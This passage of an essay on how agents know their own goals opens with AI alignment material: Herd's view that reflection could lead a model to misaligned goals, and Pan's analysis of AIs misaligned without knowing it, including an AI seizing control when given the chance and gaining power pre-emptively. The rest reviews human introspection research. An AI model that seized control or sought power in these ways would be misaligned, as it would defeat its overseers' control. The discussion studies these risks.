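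Herd doesn't claim to know how likely this is. He expects training a model to be kind will make it favour kind goals, and he thinks developers could discourage or monitor this sort of reasoning, at least for a while. In 2025, he could find no experiments that tested the idea directly. His evidence includes one long conversation in which Claude Opus 4.1 produced many of his arguments, but only with a lot of prompting.

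Such an agent also probably wouldn't be discovering anything. If it reasons about itself the way the models in *Strangers to Themselves* described themselves, it will rely on general ideas about AI, some of which come from stories about machines that turn on their makers. It could then reach a false conclusion about its goals and act on it. Similarly, people who argued for political answers they hadn't given moved towards those answers.

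### Goals an agent can't foresee

Alexa Pan considers the opposite possibility in *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Pan calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. By Pan's definition, the AI is unknowingly misaligned if its human overseers are more confident than it is that it will behave this way, and more confident about which goals it will then pursue.

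An AI could fail to predict its own conduct because it can't anticipate every situation it will meet, or because it can't tell what it would do in a situation without being in it. For example, if developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training data, it might behave well and expect to continue, until it came across an obvious chance to seize control and decided to take it. It might also change after learning how people have treated AI systems, or after long reflection on its values, the process Herd describes.

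Pan makes a rough estimate of how often this would happen, given that an AI is misaligned. Three things must be true:

- The AI can't learn its values by introspection (25 per cent).
- It can't work them out from its past behaviour or by imagining future situations (30 per cent).
- It can't discover them by running experiments on itself, but humans can (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 4.5 per cent. This is correct only if the second figure is the probability given the first condition, and the third is the probability given both. An AI that is bad at introspection may also be bad at reflection. If the second figure were 60 per cent for that reason, the result would double to 9 per cent. *Strangers to Themselves*, published later, is a reason to raise the first figure as well, at least for AIs like the ones it tested. The estimate also leaves out every case in which the humans are as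 ignorant as the AI.

An AI that doesn't know its goals could still be dangerous. Pan compares it to a woman who freezes her eggs because she isn't sure whether she will want children. An AI that suspects it may turn out to have some long-term goal could similarly try to gain power now, because power would help with almost any goal. If it sincerely expected to behave well, neither asking it directly nor using a lie detector would reveal the danger.

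One commenter objected to the assumption that an AI has the same goals in every context. A model can take on different personas, and a long conversation might bring out one whose goals differ from the usual assistant's. The assistant might know its current goals well and still have no way to examine those of a persona that hasn't yet appeared. The commenter thought that dropping the assumption made it much more plausible that an AI could be misaligned without knowing it, and Pan agreed.

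If the commenter is right, an AI's report could be accurate in the conversation where the AI gives it and false in the next. Martin was in a similar position when he told the doctor he no longer craved cigarettes. But he can remember being tempted outside that café, whereas a model often starts each conversation with no memory of the others.

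## Why self-knowledge of goals succeeds or fails: the competing explanations

People choosing homes reported fairly accurately which features had swayed them. But the stocking shoppers overlooked the effect of the stockings' position, and Fischman's cocaine users didn't know which button they preferred. A good explanation of self-knowledge has to cover both the successes and the failures. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least five explanations, and disagree about whether people usually have an underlying desire that they could come to know.

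### A mechanism that copies desires

In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that a pain and the awareness of it are separate states, and that the scan produces the awareness.

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, worked out how such a scan might handle desires. They picture the mind as containing a Belief Box and a Desire Box. Saying that something is in Ruth's Desire Box means only that it does what desires do, such as leading her to work out how to get it, not that it is stored in a particular place in the brain. Suppose the box contains "I have Saturday free". A monitoring mechanism copies those words, puts "I desire that" in front of them, and places the result in her Belief Box. She now believes, correctly, that she wants Saturday free,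 without having needed any understanding of psychology.

The main argument for a mechanism like this is that people can say what they are thinking or what they want to do next even when they are sitting still and doing nothing an observer could interpret. Nichols and Stich recall a joke in which one behaviourist tells another that he is fine, then asks him how he himself is.

The mechanism detects states but not causes, so Ruth has to reason about her mind to explain why she said yes in March. Nichols and Stich think she does this with the same common-sense psychology she applies to other people. They therefore predict that people will usually know what they want now but will often be wrong about why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson's results fit this prediction well. In one experiment, people took a placebo after hearing that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies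 in the stomach. They then tolerated stronger electric shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms of fear. Most wrongly denied that the pill had made any difference.

Research on children supports the theory less well. If children had a monitoring mechanism, they should be able to report their own desires before they can work out anyone else's. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff found that children start to do both between three and four, and start to recognise their own and other people's false beliefs at around four. Nichols and Stich reply that the parallel is largely an illusion.

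Goldman raises a different problem. The copying account doesn't explain how the mechanism tells a desire from a belief, or how it measures a desire's strength. If Ruth's Desire Box contains both "I have Saturday free" and "my colleagues need me", copying them would give her two true beliefs, but she still wouldn't know which desire is stronger, which is what she most needs to know to predict what she will do. The people choosing homes reported how much each feature mattered, so they must have had more than a copying mechanism.

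The language models that detected injected concepts don't fit the theory neatly either. A copying mechanism should identify the concept as well as detect it, but Lederman and Mahowald's models often detected an injection without identifying the concept, and guessed "apple".

Inner-monitoring theories have the most trouble explaining why some people misreport a current attitude when asked about it directly. Nichols and Stich can allow for this, because they think people sometimes also use common-sense psychology to form beliefs about their own attitudes, and these beliefs may conflict with those the monitoring mechanism produces. But they don't say which belief prevails, so almost any mistake is compatible with their theory.

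### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers objects that if people sometimes detect their attitudes and sometimes guess at them, someone has to explain when they do which, and he thinks nobody has. He proposes that they always interpret. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argued that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other minds. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts* (2011), he adds that this ability works only from sensory evidence. In one's own case, that evidence includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else has access to. So Katherine really does hear "have another" and picture a newborn, but she has to interpret both.

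His favourite evidence comes from experiments in which students write essays against their own opinions. Suppose a student strongly opposes higher tuition fees, and an experimenter gets her to write in favour of them. If she thinks she had no choice, she reports the same opinion afterwards. If she signed a form saying she wrote freely, she typically reports being much less opposed, although her arguments are no better than those of students who felt they had no choice.

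In Carruthers's explanation of the difference, the student feels bad because she seems to have freely done something harmful. When a questionnaire asks for her opinion, she tries out possible answers and gives "I don't much mind higher fees" because it makes her feel better. She then hears herself say it and believes it. If she could detect her real opinion at that moment, she would know she was lying, which should make her feel worse. She also doesn't seem to change her mind before the questionnaire arrives. If experimenters first ask how important the subject is, such students call it unimportant and then report their original opinion.

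Carruthers suggests that self-knowledge feels so direct because our mind-reading ability follows the rule that if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it. The rule saves effort when we listen to other people describe themselves. When we apply it to ourselves, we stop checking as soon as we have a first interpretation.

If Carruthers is right, people's errors about themselves should resemble their errors about others. Nisbett and Bellows found this resemblance: readers and observers gave very similar accounts of what had influenced the readers. But Carruthers's theory doesn't predict that observers will generally do as well as the people they observe. The people choosing homes could have done better than their observers because they had heard their own inner speech ("not with that kitchen") and the observers hadn't.

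The philosopher Jordi Fernández replies that the essay experiments may support the opposite of Carruthers's conclusion. People don't decide what a stranger believes by choosing the answer that makes them feel better, so if they do this with their own beliefs, they are using a different method. Carruthers answers that the bad feeling affects what the student says, and she then interprets her own words as she would anyone's, without consulting the feeling as evidence. He leaves open whether people are somewhat more reliable about themselves than about others, and denies only that their word normally settles the matter.

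Georges Rey's objection is harder to answer. He imagines lying awake with an aching leg, an itch in his ear, an advertising jingle in his head, some images of Paris and a sudden memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbour. He would have little idea what to infer from these, yet he could say confidently that he was looking forward to Paris and resented the neighbour. He concludes that sensory evidence is too limited to explain how well people know their attitudes.

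In *We Are Not All 'Self-Blind'*, Rey defends what he calls "modest introspectionism". He suggests that the mind tags its states by type, much as a computer adds ".doc" to one file and ".jpg" to another. People who make mistakes may not have attended to the tags, just as people miss obvious things in front of them when they are attending to something else. The student with the sore conscience has a motive for not attending to the tags.

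Carruthers's theory seems to imply that people know their desires less well in a quiet, dark room, where they have less to interpret. Rey knows of no study that has tested how reliable people are in such conditions. But he has no direct evidence for the tags in his own theory, and he can explain away any mistake by saying the person wasn't attending, unless someone measures attention separately.

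Desires may be easier to interpret than beliefs. *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay that draws on Carruthers's 2024 book about human motives, divides a desire into an urge to act and a felt sense that something is good or bad. It argues that the feeling enters into decisions, while the urge matters mainly because resisting it is unpleasant. If so, Katherine was right to attend to how good or bad a second child seemed to her, though she still had to work out what the feeling was about.

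### Goals outside awareness

Timothy Wilson, who ran the poster experiment, thinks people have more access to their feelings than Carruthers thinks they have to their attitudes, but less access to what drives them. His book *Strangers to Ourselves* describes an "adaptive unconscious", a set of sophisticated processes that size up situations, set goals and start actions, according to Schweitzer Online's description of the book. It is much more than Freud's store of primitive drives and painful memories, and psychoanalysis won't reveal it. Wilson advises people to pay attention to what they do and what others think of them. *Turn around to find who you really are* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of the book, reports his view that searching inward only obscures this hidden self further.

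*Knowing when to ask*, which he published the same year, holds that people have access to many of their feelings and that their self-reports often predict their behaviour well. Researchers just need to be clear about which kind of mental state they are asking about.

Wilson's view predicts that people have two sets of goals, which can differ without their noticing, and that each set influences behaviour in its own way. The research on picture stories and questionnaires fits this prediction. His view also implies that Ruth's friend, who has watched her accept projects for three years, may know something that Ruth can't find by looking inward.

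In experiments by Hahn and by Morris and Kurdi, people predicted their results on the Implicit Association Test surprisingly well. If that test measures part of the adaptive unconscious, people can apparently sense some of its contents. Hofmann and Wilson, in *Consciousness, Introspection, and the Adaptive Unconscious*, treat the extent of this awareness as a question for research. Newell and Shanks's complaint that researchers ask participants vague questions, or ask them too late, also applies to many demonstrations of unconscious influence.

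Behaviour is also harder to read than Wilson's advice suggests. An observer would learn as little from Omar's prize dinners as Omar did. Watching oneself can fail too, as it did for the cocaine users, so Ruth would have to count her projects rather than just recall them.

### Hiding a motive from oneself

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that ignorance of one's goals, treated so far as a limitation, can be useful. Someone who believes what she is saying shows none of the nervousness or effort that may give a liar away. She also has less to keep track of, and people may punish her less if they discover the truth. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who hide some facts from themselves. Trivers defines self-deception as keeping true information out of consciousness; the truth is "preferentially excluded" (quoted in Kurzban's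 2012 review of *The Folly of Fools*).

Suppose Ruth's colleagues are grateful because they think she takes on projects to help them, and their gratitude is worth 10 units to her. If she knows that she really wants to be indispensable, they see through her 40 per cent of the time, so she can expect 6 units. If she sincerely believes she is only helping, they see through her 10 per cent of the time, so she can expect 9. Not knowing her motive therefore gains her 3 units, but it also leads her to plan her life around a mistake, for example by booking holidays that she then cancels. If the harm from this is greater than 3 units, she would be better off knowing.

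Errors should therefore flatter people and concern motives that others would mind. The 2023 study of motive introspection found something like this. People whose motives fell short of their own standards misreported how much they wanted to benefit others. The hypothesis explains the stocking and morphine results much less well. Shoppers gain nothing by hiding from themselves that they chose the pair on the right, and the volunteers who worked for a dose of morphine they couldn't feel had nothing obvious to hide.

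Another problem for the theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others is that friends are not always fooled. Vazire found that friends judged people's intelligence better than the people themselves did. Perhaps people who deceive themselves fool mainly strangers, or fool friends more about their motives than about their ability.

Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, accepts that self-deception is useful but doubts that its purpose is to deceive others. It might have evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly. For instance, someone who overrates her chances may keep trying for longer, whether or not anyone is watching. Researchers could compare the two explanations by varying the audience. People should misjudge their motives most in front of judges who can reward or punish them if self-deception serves to fool others, but just as much in a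 private diary if it helps them directly.

Both ideas must explain how one mind can deceive itself. Von Hippel and Trivers appeal to dissociation, in which a person's conscious memories or attitudes differ from their unconscious ones. Their hypothesis therefore needs something like Wilson's unconscious, and it offers a reason why some of what that unconscious contains stays out of awareness.

### No settled desire to find

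All these explanations assume that Ruth wants something definite. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein showed that people would choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. In a simple example from a 1990 article by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, one bet offers an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, and the other a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When asked to choose, 71 per cent of people took the safer bet, but when asked to price each bet, 67 per cent put the higher price on the riskier one. Those percentages add up to 138, so at least 38 per cent of people must have chosen the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher.

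Pricing a bet makes people think about the amounts they could win, while choosing between bets makes them think more about their chances. The two answers can therefore rank the bets differently without either being a mistake in arithmetic. If people had been using a stored ranking, both questions should have produced the same order.

Nick Chater, a psychologist, takes this much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He begins with the heroine of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, who throws herself under a train. There is no hidden fact about what she really wanted, because Tolstoy made her up. Chater thinks a real Anna who survived would be in much the same position. Her account would be one more interpretation, with no deeper motive to make it true or false. He thinks people seem consistent because they remember what they said and did before and improvise something that fits.

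Chater's view predicts that answers will vary with the question and that people will stick to an answer once they have given it. The results of the political questionnaire fit this view well, since participants continued to lean towards answers they had never given. The women who listed reasons for liking a poster may also have constructed a preference from whatever came easily to mind.

The hardest cases for him involve drugs. When Fischman's cocaine users took desipramine, they gave a different answer about how much they wanted cocaine, but their pattern of choices didn't change. Patients who begin gambling after taking dopamine drugs also don't seem to be improvising in keeping with their past.

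In 2008, Itamar Simonson replied to the research on constructed preferences by arguing that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before they encounter anything that satisfies them. He argued that experiments with artificial choices are badly suited to finding these. The man who tried escamoles was presumably disposed to like the taste before anyone offered him the dish. Slovic's evidence is strongest for unfamiliar comparisons, such as putting a price on a bet, and someone who knows she likes coffee doesn't need to construct that preference every morning.

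Constructing an answer can also make it true. In a comparison discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Victoria McGeer likens a person who describes herself to the driver of a car. The driver can say where the car is going and then take it there, while a passenger can only predict. If Ruth tells her friends that she is someone who keeps her Saturdays free, she may find it harder to give them up.

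### Secretly trying to invade Moldova

Suppose researchers settled how people form their reports. They could still disagree about which want is the real one.

In an online discussion of how to infer people's desires, one writer argued that a world rebuilt from people's own descriptions of what they want probably wouldn't give them what they really want, and thought brain science might eventually do better. A commenter objected with a hypothetical case in which he learns that many of his seemingly random actions were subtly aimed at invading Moldova, because aliens had put something like a mind-control laser in his brain. He can't detect this aim by introspection, and a future in which Moldova has fallen looks no better to him than one in which it hasn't. Surely, he said, in an important sense he doesn't care about invading Moldova.

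If we define desire as a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, he does want it. The commenter argued that he has no reason to give this desire any weight, and asked whether it would matter if the laser were in orbit instead of inside his skull. If it wouldn't, being inside a person isn't enough to make a desire their own.

Another participant asked what would follow if the alien were evolution. People didn't choose the drives that evolution gave them, and someone might find that much of his conduct serves his status, although he doesn't value status. Disowning everything that came from evolution would leave very little, because on Byrnes's account even a hunger striker's love of freedom comes from innate drives. A third participant suspected that people's motives don't form a coherent system. The commenter accepted that his own might be a hodgepodge, but said this didn't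 make him want to look up his desires on a brain scan and follow them over what seemed right to him.

The brain-scan proposal also runs into the problem of the criterion, because it could never be tested. If you rebuilt a town to suit its residents' scans, you couldn't check the result by asking them whether they liked it, because you had already decided not to trust what they say. If you also didn't trust what they do, you couldn't check by watching whether they stayed.

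A more practical suggestion from the discussion is to test how much someone wants something by making it easier to pursue. Alice gets misty-eyed at the thought of making a living as a writer but always has a reason not to start. Bob thinks it would be nice to be a writer but has no plans to try. They write equally little, but removing the obstacles Alice complains about could show whether she wants it more. If she starts writing, the obstacles were real, but if she finds new ones, she may like the idea of being a writer more than she wants to be one.

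### When the self-model defines the values

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how machines could learn human values, offers a way to explain why the commenter needn't care about Moldova. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* he considers anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number they have seen. Suppose Leila thinks a lamp is worth £20, but seeing a random number raises her offer by a tenth of that number. After seeing 50, she offers £25. An observer can't tell from her behaviour alone whether the extra £5 is a bias or whether she likes paying more after seeing big numbers.

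Leila also has a model of herself, which she uses to plan. It predicts that she will offer £20, whatever number she sees. This prediction is wrong, but Armstrong argues that it could still be the correct account of her values, in which case the £5 is a bias.

Armstrong strengthens the case by supposing that Leila sometimes realises that the numbers affect her, and then arranges not to see them. When she doesn't realise, she does nothing. It then seems very reasonable to say she opposes the effect. He accordingly proposes to define an agent's values as the ones it models itself as having. Martin acts much as Leila does if he crosses the road to avoid the café, and so would the Moldova commenter if he switched off the laser.

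One might object that a self-model is only a story, so we have no reason to let it define anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that the self people describe when they narrate their lives is a fiction. He thinks brains produce purposeful behaviour without a central controller, just as a termite colony builds elaborate mounds without any termite in charge.

Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, answers with the example of a ship that steers by a map. The crew uses instrument readings to plot the ship's position on the map, and someone compares it with the destination and orders a new course. The crew may follow these orders without knowing where the ship is. No single sailor contains the ship's "self", and the map may have gaps, but the ship would go somewhere else without the map. Ismael thinks people's self-models can steer them in the same way, although much of their behaviour bypasses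 the model. She adds that evolution would be unlikely to produce machinery that uses so many resources if it did nothing. That argument is weaker, since von Hippel and Trivers would say that a flattering self-model is useful because it impresses other people.

Even a model that guides behaviour may not settle what the agent's goals are. A man ashamed of a harmless hobby might arrange never to be near it, which would show that he opposes the desire but not that he is right to. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it gives him what he fully prefers, though the experience stays the same. The philosopher may never know when he has finished thinking about it. The reader suggested that there might be no fact about whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong agreed that this is undetermined in principle, but thought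 people could make good judgements in practice.

His proposal changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose Ruth says that she wants to work less, then accepts another project. If her wants are whatever drives her behaviour, her statement is wrong, or at best leaves out the stronger desire. If her self-model defines her values, she is right about what she values, and her mistake is accepting the project. Her statement would be wrong only if she meant it to predict what she would do. Similarly, a woman who hides her ambition from herself would be wrong about her motives but not about her values.

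But if whatever Ruth believes about her values is true, she can't discover that she was wrong about them, as Wentworth and Lorell think people often do. Armstrong put off discussing errors and contradictions in self-models until later posts. Ruth's model could at least contradict itself, for instance if on Sunday evening she says she wants to work less, and on Monday morning she takes steps to get more work. Asking her manager to stop sending her offers would be better evidence that she wants to work less than anything she says, because she has to give something up and stick to it.

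The table sets out what each of the five explanations of self-report predicts for Ruth.

| Explanation | Ruth should be right about | Ruth should be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| Inner monitoring | What she wants now, even when she is sitting quietly | Why she acted, and perhaps how strong each desire is |
| Self-interpretation | Desires that leave clear traces in her feelings, images or inner speech | Desires whose traces are faint or fit several explanations |
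| Adaptive unconscious | Her feelings and stated goals | Goals that show only in what she repeatedly does |
| Self-deception | Motives that nobody would mind | Motives that would cost her other people's trust or approval |
| Constructed preferences | Familiar choices, and answers she remembers giving | Whether she had a preference before anyone asked |
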